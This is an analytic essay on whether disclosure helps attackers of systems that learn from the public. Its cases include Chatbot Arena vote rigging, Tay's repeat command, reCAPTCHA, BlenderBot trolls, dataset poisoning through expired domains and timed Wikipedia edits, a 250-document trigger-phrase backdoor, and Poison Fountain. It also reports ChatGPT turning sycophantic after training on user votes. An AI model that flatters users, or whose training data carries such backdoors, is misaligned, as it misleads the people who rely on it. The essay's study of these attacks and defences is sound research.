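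They tested the attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes.

| Starting place | Places gained | Votes needed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | 4 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 4 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to ask far more questions than they cast votes, because the website picks two chatbots from well over a hundred, so the target rarely appears. If the website had no defences, the attacker's main expense would be about $440 to train the recognition software.

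In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to also use contests that don't include the chatbot being promoted. Because the website calculates all the ratings together, every vote slightly affects every chatbot's rating. An attacker promoting the tenth-place chatbot can therefore vote against the ninth-place one whenever it appears. With this method, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a chatbot's rank.

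Their study also measured how much the published voting history helped an attacker, which few studies of any system have done. In their most realistic test, with 25 chatbots and about 23,000 earlier votes, an attacker with the full history raised a target by about five places on average. One who saw only the public ratings gained about three, and one who voted only when the target appeared gained fewer than two. In a larger and more idealised test with 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker with the full history and one with only the ratings both gained about ten places. The attacker without the history was also harder to detect. Withholding old votes would therefore have weakened the attack only modestly, and the website can't withhold the ratings because its purpose is to publish them.

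### Defences, and a deliberately inaccurate ranking

Arena already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote and discarded votes when an answer named its chatbot, so the $440 attack would not have worked as described. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on stronger defences, including logins and tests to tell people from bots. They also suggested giving less weight to repeated questions. An attacker would then have to prepare the recognition software for each new question, at a cost of about $2.20 per question. If each of the 18,000 questions in the table's first row had to be new, gaining one place would cost almost $40,000.

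Another defence flags people whose votes differ from everyone else's. It easily catches an attacker who votes at random in contests that don't involve the target. But the attacker can use the public leaderboard to vote for the higher-ranked chatbot in those contests, which makes their votes look much like an honest visitor's.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore tried publishing slightly incorrect ratings. An attacker who copied these would make the same errors in their votes, and the operator, who knew the true ratings, could spot the pattern. More noise let the operator catch more attackers, but it also changed the order of chatbots on the public list. An operator would have to mislead honest readers a little to catch cheats, which seems hard to justify for a website whose only product is a ranking.

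Of the other defences Min and colleagues tested, suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. Discarding votes that contradicted a chatbot's usual win rate did much less, and the team's better attacks still gained at least six places in the ranking under the strictest setting.

Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. Since then, betting markets have given outsiders a new motive. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, which pays out according to the Arena text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on December 31. In a close race, a bettor could profit by shifting the ranking until then, even if Arena later removed the fake votes. Castle acknowledges that the published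 studies don't establish what an attack would cost against today's defences.

The best-known complaint about Arena is that some companies have privileged access, and its critics want more disclosure. The study *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised Arena for letting companies test several versions of a chatbot on the website. According to The Decoder, the critics wanted every tested version to stay visible, a limit on how many a company could submit, and a record of why Arena removed chatbots. If a company tests many versions and releases the one with the best score, its rank may be partly due to luck, and readers can't judge this without seeing the others. In *Our response*, Arena disputed some of the findings and pointed out that its published policy already explained how it chose which chatbots to show.

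### Whether openness supplied the attack or the repair

Openness helped attackers in both systems. X's data made the prediction model very easy to build, and Arena's old votes gave attackers realistic data to practise on. Min and colleagues also released their code, which a later attacker could build on. But publication didn't create the weaknesses. Community Notes judged people by ratings they could choose freely, and Arena's chatbots could be identified by their style.

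Secrecy might not have kept the second weakness hidden for long. Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported it to Arena in August 2024, and Min and colleagues pointed out the threat in September. A third team was working on a similar attack around the same time. If three groups could find it independently, someone motivated to cheat probably could too.

Arena offers the clearer evidence that openness produces repairs, because outside researchers found the problem, tested it on public votes and helped the operator respond. X offers weaker evidence because, although *Gaming Consensus* used open data, most of its authors worked on Community Notes and could have run the same study on private data. Yelp and Google presumably do such work in private all the time, but outsiders can't see whether they do it well.

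People outside X have used its data to propose fixes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) adds an estimate of each rater's quality to the scoring formula, partly to resist manipulation. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) leaves X's scores unchanged and proposes an additional rule for publishing notes that never collect enough ratings. It states its guarantees explicitly so that others can check them.

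*Needs More Ratings* also reports that X has used a second scoring model since late 2025 to publish some notes with fewer ratings. Speed matters because X had published only 8.3% of the notes submitted by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. But Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings tend to be easier to manipulate, so faster publication may undo some of the protection that the fix added. Outsiders can examine this trade-off because X publishes the rules and data they need.

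Meta and TikTok adopted X's core algorithm, but Truong and colleagues found in 2025 that neither company gave researchers access to its data or its version of the code. An attacker can learn how the core of Meta's system works by reading X's code. Meta can also copy X's repair from that code, but researchers have no direct way to check whether it has.

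## Chatbots and other systems taught by the public

Researchers tested most of their attacks on Community Notes and Chatbot Arena using copies of those systems. But in a few well-known cases, members of the public set out to corrupt a live system that learned from them. Reports of these cases describe what the operator had announced and what the attackers used, so they give some idea of whether the operator's silence would have protected the system.

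### The day Tay went online

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016, and designed it to chat like an American aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said openly that Tay would learn, and Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that it would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to adapt its replies to each person. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler, before Microsoft shut it down after one day.

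The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. At 11:00, a thread about Tay began on 4chan's politics board, where many users enjoy provoking anyone they consider too proper. For nearly six hours they baited Tay more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. Some of its replies amused them, but the blogger saw no evidence that the baiting had corrupted Tay.

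At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on a feature Microsoft had not documented. If someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay would repeat whatever came next. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan with an example. From then on anyone could make Tay repeat any text and share the result.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

O'Reilly's essay attributes Tay's behaviour to poisoning, the usual explanation. But a program can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. The blogger at first believed that the repeated text also entered Tay's learning system and reappeared in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

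Tay did post some offensive tweets without the command. According to a news report of the time, copied in the AI Incident Database, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A later account in the database cites this reply as proof that Tay had absorbed language from the trolls. The blogger considers the reply a typical mistake for software that builds sentences from a large body of text. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the launch, so Tay could have connected those words without any help from 4chan.

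One tweet isn't enough to settle this. Someone would have to separate the tweets Tay repeated from those it composed, then check whether the composed ones became more offensive during the day. The surviving screenshots are poor evidence because trolls chose the most shocking tweets, and a screenshot may leave out the command that produced the tweet.

Microsoft's explanation shifted over two days. On Thursday it said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016). The same day, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a post titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but, as the blog Exploring Possibility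 Space points out, did not mention the repeat command. Such an oversight sounds more like a flaw in a single feature than like gradual learning. Tay may still have learned some abuse, and the blogger, who had no access to Tay's code, accepts that contrary evidence could turn up.

If the repeat command produced most of the worst tweets, silence about Tay's learning would have prevented few of them, because the command would have worked just as well on a chatbot that learned nothing. Microsoft had not publicized the command, whether on purpose or by accident, and this protected Tay for less than a day. Like Swire's covered pit, the command stopped being secret once one person found it.

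The promise that Tay would learn from its users may have drawn some of the trolls. But the 4chan thread's title described Tay only as a new AI from Microsoft, which was probably enough to attract them. Neff and Nagy cite earlier studies in which people were rude to chatbots and often swore at them, so chatbots can attract abuse even when nobody advertises that they learn. Microsoft would have gained more by removing the command that made Tay repeat users' words, or by filtering what it repeated, than by keeping quiet about its learning. The company had already written special responses for some subjects, such as Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

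Chatbots can learn abuse from users. The blog quotes a programmer whose chatbot apparently did, making racist remarks within a day or two of going online. The programmer traced the remarks through the logs to one especially hostile person, and the chatbot still made them occasionally months later. The story is weak evidence because it comes from an anonymous comment on a programmers' forum, but it describes real poisoning more clearly than most reports about Tay do. It involved no announcement, organised group or knowledge of the software. One talkative user can supply a large share of a small chatbot's input.

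### How reCAPTCHA withstood false answers

In 2009, 4chan users tried to rig an online poll in which *Time* magazine asked readers to rate the world's most influential people. They understood the poll's design well. They wanted 4chan's founder, known as moot, to come first, and the initials of the top 21 names to spell out a private joke. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes how their programs cast thousands of votes a minute until *Time* added reCAPTCHA, a test that only people could pass.

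reCAPTCHA showed each visitor two words from scanned books. It already knew one of them and used it to check that the visitor was human. The other was a word that text-recognition software had failed to read, and visitors' answers taught the system what it said. Once people consistently gave the same reading, reCAPTCHA could use that word to test others.

Wikipedia explained all this, and the attackers saw a way to exploit it. They planned to type the known word correctly and enter the same vulgar word for every unknown one. If reCAPTCHA accepted enough of these false readings, their programs could pass the test by always giving the vulgar word.

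The plan failed. Luis von Ahn, who led the reCAPTCHA project, explained that the system showed each unknown word to several randomly chosen people and served more than 400 million tests a week. The attackers submitted about 200,000 answers, and von Ahn estimated that they would have needed at least 100 times as many to have any effect. Ben Maurer, the chief engineer, said reCAPTCHA also had filters for people who kept typing offensive words.

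Suppose that reCAPTCHA accepted a reading when three randomly chosen people agreed on it, and that the attackers supplied one answer in every 2,000. All three people would be attackers for about one word in 8 billion. If reCAPTCHA had accepted a reading after one answer, the attackers could have mislabelled up to 200,000 words. Under the three-person rule, attackers who gave 100 times as many answers would have supplied about one in 20 and mislabelled roughly one word in 8,000.

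This defence works even when attackers know about it, because they can't choose who else will see a word. X's repair to Community Notes relies on the same kind of random choice. The reCAPTCHA engineers explained the defence in public while the story was still in the news. However, the evidence that it defeated the flood comes from those engineers. The attackers also switched to typing their votes by hand with less than two weeks of the poll left, so they never tested the defence as hard as they could have.

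Knowing how reCAPTCHA worked did make voting by hand easier. It checked only one of the two words it showed, so voters could often guess which one and type anything for the other. Music Machinery reports that this doubled their speed. Maurer thought the trick was only marginally effective, because people are not very good at guessing which word is checked.

The attackers also saved effort by working out how *Time* ranked the candidates. It rounded each person's average rating and used the number of votes to break ties. The group had calculated that it needed 191,209 votes to restore the message. This discovery and a few smaller ones saved about 46,000 of them, or almost a quarter. The attackers worked out the rule themselves, so they did not need *Time* to publish it.

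About a dozen people did most of the typing, some of them for more than 40 hours, and the message was intact when *Time* published the result. The attackers rigged the poll but failed to corrupt reCAPTCHA, the system that guarded it. The poll counted each vote directly, while reCAPTCHA accepted an answer only if strangers gave the same one.

The one thing Maurer's team recommended keeping secret was whether a site had detected a fraudulent vote. In *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, a thread started by Scott C (2009), a website developer asked for advice, and the team suggested that a site appear to accept a suspected bot's vote and delete it soon afterward, so that the filter works like Swire's hidden camera.

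### BlenderBot 3 and the people who tried to break it

Meta AI released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Its announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), disclosed far more than Microsoft had about Tay. It said the chatbot would improve through conversations and ratings, showed people how to rate a reply, and explained that Meta would use a person's behaviour across conversations to identify and discount suspicious ratings. Meta also published the code, training data and smaller versions of the model.

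Within days of BlenderBot's release, journalists were reporting its offensive replies. Fortune (2022) compared the reaction with Tay's quick withdrawal in 2016 and said that companies now treated such replies as a necessary part of training. Meta kept BlenderBot online and said it would use the 70,000 conversations it had already collected to improve the chatbot. BlenderBot had therefore not yet trained on those conversations, so users could not have taught it the offensive replies, and keeping quiet about how it learned would not have prevented them.

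Many users tried to provoke BlenderBot. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) examines about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. It classifies a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met this test. Paid reviewers judged 23% of the human messages in these adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of BlenderBot's replies.

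The people who provoked BlenderBot usually rated it honestly. The paid reviewers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. Most of these users seem to have wanted to see what the chatbot would say rather than to mistrain it. The BlenderBot results are therefore better evidence about how rude users affect a learning system than about how skilled poisoners do.

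### Deciding which teachers to trust

Meta's researchers had studied dishonest teachers separately. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) created a small test in which simulated users labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly. The rest were trolls who, in the main version, gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier then learned from about 200 of these messages, roughly ten from each user.

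To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part using a model trained on the other parts. They could then discard every label that disagreed with the prediction, or discard everything from users who disagreed too often. A combined method first removed the worst users and then the remaining suspicious labels.

The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on clean data. The last column is for "gaslight trolls", the researchers' term for trolls who submit only subtle abuse and label it safe.

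| What the classifier learned from | Helpers only | Trolls who usually give the wrong label | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both removed | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All false labels removed, using the right answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Evaluating users as well as single labels cut errors from ordinary trolls from 31% to 12%. A troll who gets a few labels right, by chance or on purpose, still looks suspicious across ten labels.

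A gentler version of the method gives each label a score,

score = *α* × (trust in this label) + (1 − *α*) × (average trust in the user's other labels),

and removes labels with low scores. Suppose *α* is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5, and the model gives a label a trust of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the label scores 0.75 and stays. If they average 0.3, it scores 0.45 and goes. Ju and colleagues also tried this method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot's users, where it found poor-quality messages better than a method that judged each one alone.

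None of the methods helped against gaslight trolls, and most made the classifier worse. A model that can't recognise subtle abuse will tend to label it safe, as the troll does, which makes the troll look trustworthy. Judging labels one at a time caught only 12% of the false ones. Removing whole users caught 63% without removing any honest labels, but it produced the highest error rate in the table, so poor detection can't be the whole explanation.

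Publishing these results showed trolls which approach would work best, but it also gave other researchers the code and the test they would need to find a remedy. It is hard to judge how much a troll could gain, because the test used very little data and half the users were trolls. An attacker could also get around the method more simply by using a new account for each label, because the method relies on seeing several labels from the same person.

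### How BlenderBot improved anyway

Meta used the BlenderBot conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. The company first built a reward model, software that rates replies as good or bad. The table shows how often the reward model was right, depending on whose judgments it learned from.

| Judgments used to train the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, without the least reliable users | 82.0% |
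| Paid reviewers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Paid reviewers' ratings and the filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

Removing unreliable users helped only slightly. Ratings from paid reviewers helped much more, although there were only a quarter as many. The comparison somewhat favours the paid reviewers, because people doing the same job also supplied the test's correct answers. Even so, BlenderBot's main protection seems to have been a source of judgments that trolls could not influence. Suciu and colleagues found similar protection when attackers could write tweets but not edit the databases that a system also relied on.

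The reward model then labeled the collected replies good or bad, and training made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Meta also discarded replies labeled good if they came from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages. After three rounds, paid reviewers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%. The share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These figures come from 213 conversations in which the users had said nothing unsafe.

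Hostile conversations needed separate treatment. In tests on a smaller model, learning from good and bad replies reduced the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64% to 60%. Xu and colleagues suspect that some replies the reward model rated as good were unsafe. They then trained the model to change the subject politely when a conversation turned abusive, but not in ordinary ones. After that, more than 99% of its replies were safe.

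The smaller model's replies got worse when it learned to imitate everything users had written, so copying the public would have been a mistake. The chatbots that Weeks and colleagues attacked learned in roughly this way, with weaker checks on what went into the training data.

Announcing a feedback channel doesn't always ruin the system that learns from it. Meta told the public how to teach its chatbot BlenderBot, and the next version was better even though about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. But Meta had months to collect the data and could pay people to check thousands of messages before training on any of them. An operator that retrains every few hours can't check its data that thoroughly.

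### How ChatGPT became too agreeable without an attack

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It did not actively announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened inside the company, including the new training signal based on users' votes.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

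The trial may have misled OpenAI in part because its measures of success included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of honest answers and 80% of flattering ones. A model trained on these votes will flatter more, and a trial that counts votes will then show an improvement. A test can catch this mistake only if it uses another measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

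How much the votes contributed is uncertain, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and newer data. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI did not report results for a version trained without the votes, which would have shown how much difference they made.

Secrecy could not have prevented this failure, since users were voting sincerely. More openness might have helped, because an outsider who knew that votes had gained influence could have tested the model for flattery immediately. But OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, so the company already knew of the risk and lacked only a test for it. Outside testers would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to delay the release over their findings.

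Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. None of this requires revealing how much a vote counts. In its account, OpenAI confirmed that votes feed into training, the channel the attacker used in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. It gave no weights, filters or timetable, so the account probably helped critics more than attackers.

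The episode also suggests that deliberate poisoning would be hard to detect. OpenAI's tests missed a change in the model's general manner that became obvious within days of the release. An attacker who used votes to plant one false claim about an obscure subject would leave much less for the tests to find.

### Separating publicity from disclosure

Tay and BlenderBot both attracted trolls soon after their operators announced that they would learn from the public. But each launch also brought news coverage, so the timing alone can't show whether the announcements or the coverage attracted the trolls.

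Shortly before BlenderBot's public launch, Meta used advertisements to bring in a small number of people. According to Xu and colleagues, these visitors had far fewer adversarial conversations than the people who came after the launch, triggered the safety filter less often, and talked less about divisive politics or Meta. If both groups saw the same notices about feedback, publicity rather than disclosure probably caused most of the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because people who click on an advertisement may differ from people who have just read that a chatbot insults Meta.

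XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot whose technology Microsoft used for Tay, also suggests that a system can survive after its developers announce that it learns. The head of its development team, quoted by Neff and Nagy, wrote that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". By 2016 it had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations. Ju and colleagues mention XiaoIce and Tay as evidence that trolls behave differently in different places. XiaoIce ran mainly on Chinese social networks, so its users or the networks' rules may explain its survival better than its design does.

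How an operator presents a system can also matter. Xu and colleagues describe LIGHT, a game in which people talk to a chatbot while playing a character and earn points for playing it well. Most players behaved well and wrote good material for the chatbot to learn from. The game gave them a goal other than provoking the chatbot, and the operator did not have to hide that it was learning.

The record of known cases is also lopsided, because reporters write about chatbots that fail in public. Three failures would be alarming if developers had announced that ten chatbots learned from users, but much less so if they had announced 3,000. The AI Incident Database collects failures like Tay's, so it would not include a chatbot that learned from the public for years without trouble, or a successful poisoning that nobody noticed. The trolls who attacked Tay wanted an audience, but someone who changed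 what a chatbot said about a product or a politician would have good reason to keep quiet.

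## Web text that language models are trained on

Tay and BlenderBot learned from people who talked to them, but large language models learn most of what they know from web pages. Anyone with a website can therefore add to the training data. An attacker can often learn from public sources which pages developers will use and when they will copy them, because researchers share datasets as lists of web addresses or as scheduled copies of well-known sites.

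### Buying addresses on a published list

The makers of large picture datasets rarely distribute the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the pictures from the original sites. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

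Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of a dataset an attacker could take over this way. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million pictures. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in some of the datasets they studied.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 (at least) |
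|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |

Older lists tend to contain more dead addresses, but new lists have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, the addresses for 0.1% of its pictures were already for sale for less than $1,000.

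Such small shares can be enough to change what a model learns. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing some of the pictures an attacker could have bought. In one test, they took 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned a particular thing, such as an apple, and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture to make the model label that picture as an apple. This worked for six of the ten pictures they tried. A similar attack made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

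They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and counted the visitors. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they sent every visitor only an error message.

They found no evidence that anyone had already done this. In CC-3M, only one domain had both a new owner and new pictures, and the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains where a picture had changed.

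The only inside knowledge the attacker in this study needs is the list of addresses, which the makers couldn't have kept secret because it is the dataset.

### Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Vandals can change a Wikipedia article, but editors usually undo the damage within minutes, so a false statement added at a random moment has little chance of reaching a model. But Wikipedia publishes a complete copy twice a month instead of letting developers crawl the live site, and its software works through the articles in a fixed order at about the same pace each time. If the software reached an article nine hours after starting last time, it will probably take about as long next time. A false edit made just before then enters the copy and stays there, even if an editor removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

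Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, announces when each copy of the site starts but not when the software reaches each article. Carlini and colleagues worked out those times by checking the public edit histories to see which edits had made it into the last copy and which had come too late. Most of their predictions for the next copy were right to within about half an hour.

They then used 18 months of data on how quickly editors removed vandalism to estimate that an attacker could get false edits to 6.5% of English articles into the copy. In other languages the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these estimates.

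Withholding the timetable would have helped little, because the edit histories reveal it. Wikipedia can't easily hide these histories, since editors use them to check one another's work.

### Repairs that hide little or nothing

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study. They also told researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. Carlini's team proposed one fix for the picture lists and two for Wikipedia.

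| Repair | Effect on what the public knows | Estimated protection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a checksum for each picture | Adds information | Blocks every changed picture |
| Copy articles in random order over 24 hours | Hides when the software will reach each article | Protects about 90% of articles |
| Hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections | Hides nothing | Cuts surviving vandalism from 50% to 10% |

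A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainers of six datasets now publish checksums, and Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to reject pictures whose checksums don't match. However, websites often resize or compress their pictures for innocent reasons, which also changes the checksums. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who insisted on matching checksums would lose two-thirds of the dataset.

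The 90% figure for random order assumes that editors take 2.5 hours to remove vandalism. An attacker who doesn't know when the software will copy a page would have to keep a false edit in place all day to be sure it was copied. An edit that lasts only 2.5 hours would stay out of the copy about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Someone with many accounts could keep restoring the edit, which would weaken the protection. Holding the copy for a day works even if attackers know the whole schedule, although it won't catch a change that looks correct to human editors. Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia adopted either repair.

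Random order is the only one of the three that keeps anything secret, and Wikipedia could still announce the method. The order would be new for each copy, like X's random choice of contributors to rate a note. For the picture lists, Carlini and colleagues suggested more openness, with a public log of what each maintainer distributes, so that nobody could quietly give one user a different list from everyone else.

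The paper's reviewers complained that the attack on picture lists works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Three more came out without checksums after the paper's first release, so the public warning didn't reach, or didn't persuade, everyone who could have acted on it.

These repairs don't work for Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many developers use for training, because nobody has a trusted original of each page to compare with and no editors review the changes. A developer could choose to trust only material that appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. How much protection that offers depends on how many poisoned pages an attack needs.

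### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Poisoning a model trained on a trillion words would then take a billion words, which few attackers could slip in.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted each model to write normally until it saw the phrase and then produce nonsense.

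The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. The text was visibly broken when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger phrase, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

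Hillel and colleagues had argued that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, and this is much stronger evidence for the same idea. Two smaller sets of experiments also supported it. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the attack's success. The second attack requires tampering with the data used for final adjustments, which companies often buy from contractors, and it is less clear how an outsider would do that.

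The main result comes from models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading ones, and from an attack that makes them produce gibberish, which is easy to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish attack survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When they continued training the English-to-German model on clean text, the effect slowly weakened. They also put the documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

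### Why the researchers published the number

Souly and colleagues wrote that their paper could make malicious people more likely to try poisoning. The weakness they studied lies in how language models learn, so no single operator could fix it before publication. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, could warn the people who ran particular datasets.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for going ahead:

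1. The defender moves second. An attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.
2. Developers need to know. One who believed that poisoning required millions of documents might not look for 250.
3. Attackers gain little. Their main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer.

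The researchers also withheld their code and data, and pointed out that other people had already published the attack itself.

The second reason seems the strongest. Moving second helps a developer only if the inspection finds something, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests can miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Documents full of gibberish would be easy to filter out, but an attacker with a subtler aim would write more natural ones. The third reason is sound but limited, as Carlini and colleagues had already published two ways of getting material into training data.

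None of this addresses people who only considered poisoning a model after hearing how little it took. The paper describes the limits, but the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* introduced the work with a simpler message, that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed".

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, three months after that announcement, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed bad data to the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. According to Futurism, the group says on its website that it agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The data includes code with logic errors and other bugs. One of the organisers told The Register that members work for major US AI companies,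 but nobody outside the group appears to have confirmed this.

The research does seem to have influenced Poison Fountain. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, a summary of The Register's report, says the project was inspired by research showing that poisoning attacks are practical even with a small amount of bad data, which closely fits the 250-document study. The project is therefore the best sign so far that publishing research on how models learn can encourage people to attack them.

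It is weaker evidence that the research created new attackers. The organisers said they were acting out of fear of AI and that regulation could no longer stop it. Artists were already using software that adds disruptive patterns to their pictures to stop models from copying them. People this determined might have tried something similar without the study, but the study gave them a reason to expect success and a respectable source to cite when recruiting others.

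They may also have taken the wrong lesson from the study. Its poisoned models wrote normally whenever the trigger phrase was absent, as intended. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse at everything, and the finding that 250 documents can teach a model to react to one rare phrase is weak evidence of how much buggy code that would take. Models already learn to program from public code that contains plenty of bugs.

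The campaign also faces a disclosure problem, because it has to tell the public how to take part. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities that argue about AI, explains that the service generates new poisoned code and text for every request, and that website owners set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests to it. AI companies can request the same material and use it to train a filter. Blocking the service's address wouldn't be enough, since the text reaches crawlers through ordinary websites. Futurism said it was unclear whether companies could easily filter the material out.

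Some people see such campaigns as legitimate protest. An essay published by Stuff (2026) presents data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience and compares it to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Unlike fans who coordinate to promote a musician, Poison Fountain aims to make the system fail for everybody who uses it.

### The Pravda network and Common Crawl

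The pro-Russian Pravda network has published millions of articles, and propaganda researchers suspect that it writes them mainly for machines to read. The two conflicting audits of chatbots' answers, by NewsGuard and by Alyukov and colleagues, mostly concern how chatbots use live pages they look up, not whether the network has changed what models learn in training.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl. In November 2024 the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site, and a year later it held about 40,000. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to collect. A monthly crawl covers about 2 billion pages, so even if one crawl held all 40,000, they would make up one page in 50,000.

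Developers filter pages and remove duplicates before training, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. To check whether known articles had reached a large open model from Meta, DFRLab gave it their openings and tested whether it could continue them.

| Source | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| One article by the Russian broadcaster RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the whole article |
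| A news site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
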